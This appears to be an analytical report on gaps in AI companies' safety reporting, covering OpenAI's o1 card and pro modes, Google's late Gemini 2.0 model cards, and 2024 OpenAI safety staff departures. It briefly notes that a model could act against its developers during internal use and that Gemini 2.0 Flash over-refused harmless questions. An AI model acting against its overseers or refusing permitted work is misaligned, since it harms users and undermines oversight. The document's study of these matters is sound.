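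The researcher proposed giving testers some advantage over later users. Testers might, for example, work with a version that has not learned to refuse requests, or train the model further on the task being tested. If the model still fails, ordinary users probably won't get it to succeed either. OpenAI had taken this approach in its early biology tests, when it gave experts a version without the usual refusals, but the researcher said that testers rarely get such a substantial advantage. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had done its specialised training for biological misuse tests only on older, less capable models, so it was unclear how o1 would have performed after the same training.

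The o1 testers were mostly at a disadvantage. They had an older version and limited time, and METR did not know the tool format. The missing safeguards may have helped the government testers, since their version was likely to refuse less often, but its tool use was faulty.

The defence can still succeed if the margin of safety was large. In the invented example above, a model scored 40 and might have reached 61 with easy fixes. If danger begins at 90, the test is good enough, because even fixing all 42 spurious failures would leave the model at 82. But if it begins at 50, the test result is wrongly reassuring.

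For o1 the margin was probably large enough in most areas. OpenAI rated the model low for cybersecurity and autonomy, and medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its rules prohibited deploying a model rated above medium, so in the two low categories the tests would have had to understate the risk by two levels for the release to break them. Zvi, a severe critic of the card, would not have been surprised if o1 deserved a medium rating in more areas, but he would have been surprised by a high one.

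The final model most needed testing in biology, where the rating was already at the limit and o1-preview's score had risen by 6.5 points between the near-final and final versions. The American institute's findings, which also describe the early version of o1, are somewhat reassuring. On multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, early o1 did about as well as the best existing models. Without extra tools, it scored below human experts on every set but one, which involved reading tables. Access to bioinformatics software raised its scores, especially on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

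The card could be inadequate even if the decision to release o1 was sound. OpenAI's staff could compare the checkpoint with the final model and judge whether the margin was big enough. Outsiders had no such comparison for the severe-risk tests, so they had to trust that judgement, even though the purpose of publishing the results was to let them check it.

Developers still have reason to test a model before it is finished. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), published three days before R1, argues that some dangers arise before release. Thieves could steal a model's weights, employees could misuse it, or the model could act against its developers' wishes while they used it internally. METR therefore wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before using a model widely in-house, as well as before releasing it to the public. On this view, OpenAI was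 right to test an early checkpoint of o1, but should also have tested the version it was about to release.

Even testing the released version may not reveal the full risk. A commenter on the essay *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* pointed out that the most capable version of a model does not exist yet on launch day, because people go on building better scaffolds and training it for special purposes. The METR researcher had seen o1-preview's coding improve substantially after release as people built new scaffolds for it, and expected the same for o1. Tests before launch cannot fully cover such gains, which makes it more important to test the strongest version available and avoid the additional error of using an outdated checkpoint.

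A developer can limit the extra work by rerunning on the final model only the tests whose results are most likely to change. OpenAI soon did better than this. Its *o3-mini system card* lists the checkpoints it covers and takes most of its results from the launched model.

### More cards to write

Roon's account suggests that workload was the main cause. OpenAI was releasing models faster than before, each needed a system card, and repeating the severe-risk tests for every late improvement would have taken time from people who were already busy. The launch calendar probably made this worse. Transformer reported at the time that OpenAI planned to announce something new every day for the next week or so, which made it hard to postpone o1 for another round of tests. The tests were also voluntary, and one commentator thought the researchers had found them a nuisance and had done as much as they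 considered necessary for a model they did not believe to be dangerous.

Workload explains why OpenAI did not repeat the tests, but not why it labelled the results poorly, since a sentence at the top of the severe-risk results would have taken a few minutes to write. One reader of Zvi's article suspected that the poor labelling was deliberate, reasoning that a company attracts less criticism for a vague card than for none. No direct evidence supports this, and roon's evident puzzlement suggests carelessness. OpenAI had also been open about a similar gap in September, when the final scores were higher and it had nothing to gain by hiding them.

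OpenAI was also not unusually secretive for its industry. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared safety reporting for models including o1, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and R1. It rated OpenAI's reporting on o1 the most transparent because the company gave results from before and after it applied safeguards. Those results were valuable, but as Zvi pointed out, OpenAI left readers unsure which model they described.

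DeepSeek is an unlikely cause. The o1 launch came 15 days after R1-Lite-Preview and more than six weeks before R1, so the preview could have put pressure on OpenAI. But OpenAI had already run its severe-risk tests on a near-final model in September, before either DeepSeek release. In the posts Zvi quotes, roon blamed the pace of OpenAI's own progress and did not mention a competitor.

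## o1 pro and the later pro models

On the day OpenAI released o1, it began selling o1 pro mode, a setting that uses more computation for each answer. The launch page included the mode's results in mathematics, programming and science, but no safety results. OpenAI has since sold pro modes of most of its leading models, and critics have asked since 2025 whether such a setting needs its own safety report.

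### What OpenAI sold in December 2024

OpenAI announced o1 pro mode in a livestream on 5 December 2024 as part of ChatGPT Pro, a new $200-a-month subscription (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*). Subscribers picked the mode from a menu. Its answers took so long that ChatGPT showed a progress bar and notified users who had moved to another conversation. Developers could not yet build products on it, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Higher Reasoning*.

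In *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* (2024), OpenAI described o1 pro mode as a version of o1 that "uses more compute to think harder". It reported that pro mode beat both o1 and o1-preview on competition mathematics, competitive programming and PhD-level science questions. It also used a stricter measure, "4/4 reliability", which counts a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly in all four attempts. A model that gets a question right 80% of the time would pass this test about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and one that gets it right 95% of the time would pass about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), so a 15-point gap grows to about 40 points.

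Reliability also affects the risk of misuse. Someone without the training to spot mistakes in a laboratory procedure gains much more from a model that is nearly always right than from one that is right four times in five. OpenAI's safety tests should therefore have measured the improvement in reliability that the company was advertising.

OpenAI appears never to have published separate safety results for o1 pro. The launch page has none, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* have no entry for o1 or o1 pro in December 2024, or for the later release of o1-pro to developers through OpenAI's API. Developers had access by 12 May 2025, when Willison (2025) remarked that o1-pro cost 15 times as much as o3 through the API.

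The o1 system card was a limited guide to o1 pro's risks, because OpenAI had run the severe-risk tests on an earlier checkpoint of o1. Anyone judging o1 pro from those results had to account for both the later training and the extra computation.

### How extra computation raises a score

After training, the same model weights can produce better or worse answers depending on how much computation goes into each one. A reasoning model with more time can check its steps and abandon a bad approach. A developer can also run the model several times on the same question and choose among the answers, which OpenAI calls parallel test-time compute ("test time" means when the model is answering). OpenAI has described GPT-5's pro mode this way, but on the launch page for o1 pro it disclosed only that the mode thinks longer.

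If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. But the system still has to identify the successful attempt. This is easy in hacking, where it can run the attack and check whether it works. It is much harder for a question about a laboratory procedure, where the system may have to choose the most common answer.

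Voting strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. If a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a majority of five attempts will be right about 68% of the time. If it picks the right one only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. These figures hold only for independent attempts, and real attempts are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a question will often misunderstand it every time.

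The gains are therefore uneven, and the standard model's score doesn't predict them. Epoch AI's *o3-pro* gives o3-pro, which OpenAI released in June 2025, the same overall capability score as the standard o3, 147. But o3-pro scored 97% to o3's 89% on a test of understanding long stories, and 59% to o3's 61% on a set of abstract puzzles. Zvi's *o3 turns pro* (2025) collected other results, including a rise from 79.5% to 87.3% on a word-grouping test and a score far below o3's on a test of coding with tools.

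This matters when a safety test has a danger threshold. As with results from an outdated checkpoint, the standard model's result is a good enough substitute for the pro mode's if it is far below the threshold, but if it is close, even a small gain could put the pro mode over the threshold.

The standard model's result is also more likely to understate a pro mode's abilities when a test scores only one answer to each question. In its hacking tests, OpenAI gives the standard model twelve attempts at each challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, so running the model in parallel adds less.

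Extra computation might also make a model safer in some respects. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) says that these models can reason about OpenAI's safety policies when they receive potentially unsafe requests. With more time, they may be better at recognising such requests when they are disguised. A pro mode could therefore be both more capable of harm and more likely to refuse, and the net effect can only be determined by testing.

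### What OpenAI published for its later pro modes

| Pro mode | Released | Safety results |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | None of its own; OpenAI referred readers to the o3 card |
| GPT-5 pro | 7 August 2025 | Separate biology tests; standard results for the rest |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Outside researchers found none |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Outside researchers found none |
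| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Separate tests in certain cases |

For o3-pro, OpenAI published a page of capability results in its release notes, including that expert reviewers preferred it to o3 in every category tested. The only safety information was a sentence saying that o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3" and referring readers to the o3 card for details. That card, by then 55 days old, had placed o3 below the "High" risk threshold in all three categories that OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework tracked, but Zvi pointed out that OpenAI had not updated the card for o3-pro.

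Two months later, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. It defined the pro mode, gpt-5-thinking-pro, as the standard reasoning model with parallel computation. OpenAI judged its results for the standard model to be "strong proxies" for the pro mode and did not rerun most of the tests. It made an exception for biology, because the extra computation could raise some scores and the standard model was already near the High threshold. This is the right principle, since a substitute result is least reliable near a threshold. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the standard model as High for biological and chemical risk and applied the matching safeguards.

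OpenAI does not seem to have visibly applied the principle to the next few pro models. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Mahajan and a co-author (2026) looked for safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro and found only a system card for the standard model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. They had found the same gap with GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI may have tested both pro models privately, but Mahajan and the co-author said they would bet significant money that it had not tested GPT-5.4 Pro as thoroughly as the standard model.

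They came across the problem by accident. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which they were using to run tests, mistakenly ran a set of biology research questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the standard model and spent $6,000 of computing budget. The pro mode did much better than they expected. On questions about reading scientific figures, it scored around 78% without tools, about the same as Opus 4.6 with them. They tried to check this against OpenAI's own results but found none to compare it with.

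GPT-5.4 Pro also had impressive capability scores. Mahajan and the co-author compared it with the best models from Google and Anthropic:

| Test | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information on the web | 89.3% | 85.9% | 84.0% |
| Abstract puzzles | 83.3% | 77.1% | 68.8% |
| Expert questions, with tools | 58.7% | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| Expert questions, without tools | 42.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% |

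From these scores they expected GPT-5.4 Pro to lead on tests of virology and other biology as well. That is a reasonable guess, but the companies had not all given their models the same tools. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI runs its models on its own servers and can filter dangerous requests there. They complained that outsiders had lost a way to track how fast dangerous abilities were growing.

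### Does a setting need its own report?

OpenAI says that a pro mode and its standard version are the same model, so one set of results can mostly serve for both. A commenter on Mahajan's post suggested the reasoning behind this. Safety tests should establish that a model is safe to release even if a malicious user builds scaffolding around it, and a pro mode is probably just scaffolding that generates several lines of reasoning and selects the best. Users can already build something similar by asking the standard model the same question many times and having a model choose among the responses. Their version would be cruder because OpenAI does not show developers the model's full reasoning.

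This is a strong argument against requiring a second card, but it means the first one has to cover a lot. If anyone with enough money can turn o3 into something close to o3-pro, OpenAI should test o3 with about as much computation as such a person could buy. A pro mode would then need only a sentence of documentation. If OpenAI tests o3 only at ordinary settings, the card may understate the risks of o3 itself.

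Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected when o3-pro came out. In remarks that Zvi quotes, he argued that a system card, as its name implies, should cover more than the model. A user of o3-pro deals with the model, the extra computation and whatever method OpenAI uses to choose an answer, and the danger depends on what these can do together.

Brundage was not very worried about o3-pro, which he suspected was at the same risk level as o3. He also accepted that OpenAI might have good reason to skip a full assessment, for instance if the results would barely change and staff had other launches to prepare for, but he thought it should say so. He was more concerned that careless habits would persist as models became more dangerous.

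Zvi took much the same view. He would have accepted a statement that OpenAI had tested o3 at high computation all along, or that it had tested o3-pro privately and found no important difference, which he guessed was what had happened. He rejected a third excuse, that a product sold only to $200 subscribers does not count as a release. That excuse would have failed anyway, because OpenAI announced o3-pro for the API and for ChatGPT's Team subscribers on the same day, according to its release notes.

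The way OpenAI sells pro modes supports the critics. It lists them as separate models in the API and gives them their own benchmark results. GPT-5.4 Pro cost $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens, twelve times the price of GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) OpenAI charges more because the answers are better, so it can hardly assume that they improve only on harmless subjects. But the price mostly reflects the computation, and o3-pro's results suggest that using much more computation can improve ability quite modestly.

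Mahajan and the co-author did not know about this earlier debate. Their post originally presented GPT-5.2 Pro as the first case and said the safety community had largely ignored it. Then a reader pointed them to OpenAI's statement about o3-pro, and one of them found a similar passage in the GPT-5 card. In a prominent correction, they wrote that the problem went back at least to o3-pro, that others had noticed it, and that pro models were probably "fancy scaffolding" on the standard ones. They added that they should have looked harder into what the pro models were.

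The correction undercuts the post's title, since OpenAI had published safety results for the model inside GPT-5.4 Pro. In the comments, one author conceded that "system" would have been more accurate than "model", but stood by the post's recommendation that a team of one to three people run a standard set of dangerous-capability tests on any major release without a substantial card. The recommendation still makes sense, because such a team could measure how much a pro mode adds without deciding whether it is a new model.

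### GPT-5.5 Pro and the expert baseline

In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI again treated the standard model's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, but tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks". Two of the biology results show how well the proxies worked.

One multiple-choice test covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn in a laboratory. Lacking it would hinder someone trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI compares scores with an expert baseline of 80%. GPT-5.5 scored below the baseline and GPT-5.5 Pro scored just above it, at 81.67%, so the standard model's result was not a good proxy for the pro model's. OpenAI reported the pro score in a sentence under the chart but not in the chart itself.

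The other test measures general knowledge of biochemistry. OpenAI had decided in advance that a jump of 30 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking would call for further investigation.

| Model | Score | Gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 30.97% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.32% | 1.35 points |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.26% | 8.29 points |

The pro mode's gain was about six times the standard model's but still far short of 30 points. The standard result therefore led to the right conclusion, although it was a poor estimate of what the pro mode could do.

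The pro mode's 81.67% had no effect on safeguards either. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High for biological risk, and one score slightly above an expert baseline would not have moved the model to the next level, Critical. A similar result could have mattered more for o1 pro, because OpenAI had rated o1 medium for biological threats, the highest rating its rules then allowed for a release. If the extra computation had raised o1's biology scores enough to justify a high rating, OpenAI should not have released the pro mode. Such an increase was unlikely, but the published results could not rule it out.

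Zvi thought OpenAI's selective approach was fine in most cases, but he complained in his review, *GPT 5.5* (2026), that the charts compared GPT-5.5 Pro with GPT-5.4 Thinking and left out GPT-5.4 Pro. Without GPT-5.4 Pro's score, readers could not tell how much of the 8.29 points came from a better model and how much from the pro setting. The gap that Mahajan and the co-author found in March made the April results harder to interpret.

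OpenAI did not run its professional-level hacking challenges on GPT-5.5 Pro, because the standard model had already solved nearly all of them. This was sensible, but a test that the standard model almost passes in full cannot measure what the pro mode adds. Scores on harder tests could still improve. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested o1 under an earlier name, found that GPT-5.5's hacking scores kept rising as it allowed more computation, up to its limits of 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. A standard model's score therefore depends on how much computation testers allow, so there is no single score for a pro mode to exceed.

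### A practice older than R1

OpenAI still sells pro modes with its newest models. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, and OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra Pro* describes the pro version as the same underlying model with its reasoning mode set to "pro". OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* now lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month.

OpenAI began selling pro modes without separate full safety reports 46 days before DeepSeek released R1. Pressure from the R1 preview may just possibly have been a cause in December 2024, but it doesn't explain well why the practice continued into 2026. OpenAI's stated reason, that the underlying model is the same, has nothing to do with competition. The time and computation needed for testing probably also played a part, since a full set of tests takes much more of both on a pro mode than on the standard model.

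OpenAI's disclosure also improved in some respects after R1. It gave no explanation on the launch page for o1 pro, one sentence for o3-pro, and a stated policy with some separate tests for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The improvement was not steady, since results are missing for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. But o1 pro is still probably the worst-documented pro mode, because even the results for its standard version came largely from an earlier checkpoint.

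These cases count as documentation lapses only if a pro mode is a release in its own right. The White House commitments did not specify whether it is, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that a pro mode was not a new model. A comparison of the periods before and after R1 can use either definition, as long as it uses the same one for both. Counting o3-pro as a lapse in 2025 but leaving o1 pro out of the baseline would make OpenAI's record seem to worsen when its practice had not changed.

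## Gemini 2.0 and Google's experimental releases

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.0 is about when a release begins, whereas the one over o1 pro was about what counts as a separate model. Google opened Gemini 2.0 Flash to the public as an "experimental" model on 11 December 2024, declared it generally available on 5 February 2025 and published the first model card for it on 15 April. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, so the lapse began either 40 days before R1 or 16 days after it, depending on which release date counts.

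### The 2.0 models and their dates

In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called Gemini 2.0 the company's most capable model yet. From the day of the announcement, Gemini users worldwide could select 2.0 Flash on the web, and any developer could build on it. Google restricted image and speech output to selected partners and expected to make the model generally available in January.

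Google had already released a larger 2.0 model, gemini-exp-1206, in its developer tools, apparently on 6 December, given its name. A developer, qvu217720, pointed out in *Gemini AI Experimental 1206 has publised but they didn't update the changelog* that Google's changelog had no entry for it. Paying subscribers to the Gemini app also got the model, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in December* (2024). It reached phones in January, as 9to5Google reported in *‘Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental’ mentioned, but is not here yet* (2025). Google later listed it as a version of Gemini 2.0 Pro.

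Most of the release dates below come from Google's developer log. The model card dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists when Google published or last updated each card.

| Model | First public access | General availability | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Pro | About 6 December 2024, as gemini-exp-1206 | Never | None listed |
| 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | 5 February 2025 | 15 April 2025 |
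| 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | None logged | None listed |
| 2.0 Flash-Lite | 5 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 10 April 2025 or earlier |

Of the three models that were public before R1, only 2.0 Flash ever appeared in Google DeepMind's list of cards. The most striking omission is 2.0 Pro. When Google (2025) released an updated version on 5 February, it described the model as better at coding and complex prompts than any it had released before. Google DeepMind notes in a footnote to the list that 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only", which seems to be its reason for the missing card.

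Google may have started sharing 2.0 models even earlier. It wrote in the December announcement that it had been sharing experimental versions of Gemini 2.0 "over the past month". Its log lists two experimental models from that month, gemini-exp-1114 on 14 November and gemini-exp-1121 a week later, and both were probably early versions of 2.0. If the first was a 2.0 model, Google let the public use the new family without a model card six days before DeepSeek released even the preview of R1.

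### What Google published about safety

The safety section of the December announcement mostly described procedures. Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Committee had helped identify risks, and Google had used Gemini 2.0 itself to generate tests and training data for making the model safer. Google was also working on privacy controls for one research prototype and on making another resist malicious instructions hidden in websites and emails.

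Google wrote that it was performing "extensive risk assessments and safety and assurance evaluations", but gave no results. It also did not mention its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy under which it tests models for severe risks. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates the first version of that policy to May 2024, so it had been in force for seven months. Google did report capability results, including a score of 83.5% for a web-browsing prototype.

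When Google made 2.0 Flash generally available in February, it added two short paragraphs on safety, again without reporting any results. One described a training method in which Gemini criticises its own answers, and the other described automated attacks on the model to find weaknesses.

The same month, Google wrote in its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) that it publishes model cards for its "most capable models". By then, Gemini 2.0 Flash had been public for about eight weeks without one. The dangerous-capability tests Google described in the report, including tests of hacking and self-proliferation (whether a model could spread copies of itself), were of an earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

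On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then two weeks old, had no model card. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which their article was not about, also had no card, although it had been public for 119 days and generally available for 63. Google published the 2.0 Flash card six days later. The article may have led Google to publish it sooner, though a Google spokesperson had already said on 2 April that model cards were "forthcoming".

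Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) is six pages long. It has a full page of capability benchmarks and five safety results. The safety results all come from automated tests and are reported relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Test | Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to text | −1.0% | Slightly safer |
| Harmful answers in several languages | −1.0% | Slightly safer |
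| Harmful answers about images | +1.5% | Slightly less safe |
| Tone of refusals | +1.5% | Slightly better |
| Following instructions safely | No change | |

These are differences in percentage points, and Google did not give the starting rates. A fall of one point would halve the rate if Gemini 1.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 2% of the test prompts, but would barely change it if the starting rate were 20%. Google wrote that violation rates for images "remained low" despite the small rise, but readers could not check what it meant by low.

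Google said the model's main safety limitations were that it was occasionally preachy and tended to refuse harmless questions, such as "Do I sound Italian?" This is useful to developers but of little help to someone worried about biological weapons or hacking.

In the card, Google listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework among those it had run, but it published no scores or conclusions from them. It promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". The card was late and contained little about severe risks. OpenAI's GPT-4o card was also late, coming 87 days after the model's release, but it included the severe-risk ratings.

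The card also does not show whether anyone tested 2.0 Flash for severe risks before its experimental release in December 2024. Google wrote that it had tested the model under its framework "prior to release", which could mean before that release or before general availability in February 2025. The benchmarks in the card are for the generally available version, and the card links to the second version of the framework, which Google published that February. Google may, however, have linked to the latest version of a policy it had applied all along.

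### Whether an experiment needs a report

Google's case for waiting depends on its definition of an experimental model. In late 2024 Google told developers that such models were for gathering feedback, not for use in finished products. It could replace one with another without notice, and it did not guarantee that any would become stable. It would use what it learned to decide how to release models more widely.

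On this view, an experimental release is a late stage of testing, and the full report should come at the end. Google wrote part of this policy into its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), promising one detailed technical report per model family, with the next due after the 2.5 models became generally available.

Google has a point about models that are still changing. Around 30 January it released an updated 2.0 Flash to all Gemini app users. A card from December would have described the older version, and readers might have mistaken its results for the new version's, much as Zvi did with the o1 card. Public use also reveals faults that a company's own testers miss.

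Google writes in the 2.5 Pro model card that it may update model cards to include new evaluations "as the model is improved or revised". It could have published a short card in December, stated which version it had tested, and revised the card in February.

Critics mainly answer that the public could already use the models. Transformer made this argument in March 2025, days after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro under the same experimental label. Without a card, outsiders could not know whether Google had tested the model at all, or how much risk society was taking by having it "out in the wild". Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, worried in Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) that Google might be withholding its results until a model's full release.

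The critics are right about severe risks. Telling people not to use a model in finished products discourages a bank from building a customer service system on it, but doesn't stop someone who wants help with a cyberattack, because that person only needs access to the model. Google's page warning developers about experimental models also describes them as "available for all users".

The "experimental" label is a weaker excuse because access was broad. In its February progress report, Google said it launches models gradually, first testing them internally, then sharing them with trusted testers, then opening them to a small portion of users, such as paying subscribers. It gave Gemini 2.0 as an example. Google did limit image and speech output to partners, but it made text output from 2.0 Flash available to every Gemini user on the first day. OpenAI's staged launch of GPT-4o is a weak excuse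 for the same reason.

Google could also have argued that 2.0 Flash was not powerful enough to require a report. It called Flash its "workhorse" model, and the July 2023 White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier. There is little evidence that Flash passed that frontier, since OpenAI had released o1 six days earlier and Google compared Flash only with its own models in the card.

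The September 2023 wording, which set the threshold at the company's own best model, would probably have covered 2.0 Flash. In the model card, 2.0 Flash beats Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten of 13 benchmarks, though it falls well behind on one test of very long documents (70.5% to 82.6%). The argument that the wording didn't apply is even weaker for 2.0 Pro, which Google described as its best model yet for coding and complex prompts.

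None of the commitments defined a public release, so Google could say it had not clearly broken a promise in December. But if a safety report is meant to let outsiders judge a risk before many people are exposed to it, the report's delay must be measured from the start of that exposure.

### Counting from December or from February

The two methods give quite different results for 2.0 Flash.

| Start of the count | Days until the card | Position relative to R1 |
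|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024, first public access | 125 | 40 days before |
| 5 February 2025, general availability | 69 | 16 days after |

People can cite the same model and the same card as evidence that Google's reporting was already poor before R1 (the first row) or that the race that followed R1 was to blame (the second row).

The second row depends on a small delay in the general release. Before anyone outside DeepSeek could have used R1, Google had planned that release for January. If it had come by January 19, both counts would have started before R1. The release came in February, slightly later than planned, so R1 did not make Google bring it forward.

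Even if the lapse is counted from February, R1 is not a good explanation for the missing card. Google had already gone 40 days without one when DeepSeek released R1. R1 could have caused the lapse only if Google had been planning a card for the general release and dropped the plan under pressure. That is possible, but nothing Google published in December promised a card with general availability. R1 could more easily explain why the wait after 5 February was so long, for instance if staff had to move to other launches, but the dates alone are not enough to show whether it does.

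The choice of method matters even more for 2.0 Pro and 2.0 Flash Thinking, because Google never made either model generally available. Their missing cards are lapses only if counted from public access, which puts the start of 2.0 Pro's lapse about 45 days before R1. Counting from general availability removes both lapses from the record and moves the third December lapse to after R1.

This makes general availability a poor starting point for comparing the two periods, and using it also lets Google decide when, or whether, the count begins. If the count starts at first public access instead, each of Google's experimental versions could be counted as a separate lapse. That would exaggerate the total, so it seems fairer to count 2.0 Pro once, from December, and to treat the February version as an update.

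### The preview label since 2025

Later in 2025, Google mostly switched from calling its main models "experimental" to calling them "preview". The new label meant little, because Google had always described its experimental models as available "in Preview". The change in documentation was more important.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) carries the same date, and in it Google wrote that it was giving more information than in earlier cards. Google published a separate report that month on its Frontier Safety Framework tests. A commenter on Zvi's newsletter, thezvi, was glad that the card and safety results came with the release this time, but complained that Google had not named its outside testers.

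| Model | Label at release | Release | Card date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Preview | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Preview | 17 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Preview | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Generally available | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generally available | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
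| Gemini 4 Argon | Generally available | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 |

Google DeepMind's list gives only the latest date for each card. A date on release day is still good evidence, because a card that Google last changed that day must have existed by then. (A later date would leave the first publication uncertain.)

Under a rule that required reports only at general availability, Google would not have owed one for the flagship models it offered the public for most of a year. It shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview on 9 March 2026, after 111 days, and directed users to the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The log has no entry for the general release of either model up to mid-October.

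Google's practice with Gemini 3 weakens its earlier case for waiting, because the company evidently can publish severe-risk results for a model that is still a preview and may soon be replaced. Google started doing so before California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, so the law's deadline cannot by itself explain the change, although the company may have been preparing for it.

Frequent releases have not stopped Google from publishing model cards either. Google released four Flash models between May and September 2026 while repeatedly delaying its larger Pro model (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). All four have cards dated on the day of release, even though critics were asking whether Google could still keep up with its rivals. Evidently, a company under heavy competitive pressure can still publish a card on time if it has made the card part of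 the launch.

Google returned to staged access with Gemini 4, starting with a much smaller group than before. It gave Gemini 4 Argon to a few cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and made it generally available 13 days later. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on the day of the general release, described Google's approach to safety. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, including assessments of weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and sections on outside testing. This release was much closer to the gradual approach Google had claimed for Gemini 2.0.

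The record for the next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, is less clear. Google announced it on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026), and at first only cyber defenders could use it (Constantin, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, 2026). It opened to developers and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). On 23 November, Google DeepMind's list of model cards still had no entry for it. Google may have published a card elsewhere and been slow to update the list, so the missing entry is not enough to count Carbon as a lapse.

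## Departures of safety staff from OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers during 2024, including several who had worked on its early system cards. It is unclear whether its reports got worse because the people who knew how to write them had left. Some of the dates fit this explanation, but by August 2024 OpenAI had given most of the system card work to other people, and it published one of its better cards, for o1-preview, soon after a long run of departures.

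### May and the Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned within two days of the GPT-4o launch on 13 May. They led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had created in 2023 to find out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. At first Leike posted only "I resigned". He gave his reasons on 17 May, the day the press confirmed that OpenAI had dissolved the team, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.

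Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources, but Fortune (2024) reported that it never kept this promise. Five people familiar with the team's work backed Leike's account and said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the board fired and soon reinstated Sam Altman. Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" (Silicon UK, *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*). Sutskever made no similar complaint, and Fortune (2024) took his farewell statement to suggest that he did not leave over safety.

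Gretchen Krueger's resignation got less attention but is more relevant to documentation, because she had co-led the GPT-4 system card. She gave notice on 14 May, a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. According to Business Insider, she later wrote that she shared their concerns and had others, and she called for improvements in "transparency; documentation; policy enforcement" and several other areas. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o without a system card the day before she resigned, but she did not give that as her reason.

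Later that month OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee under Altman, as Chris Morris reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. Several of its first members soon changed jobs. By April 2025, only the head of security and the new chief scientist were still in the same or similar roles, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

### The second half of the year

In July, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, who ran the Preparedness team responsible for OpenAI's tests for severe risks, to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that the move was especially alarming because Madry had at one point been the only safety-focused person at the company with any power. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced Madry, and Tejal Patwardhan took over the team's daily work.

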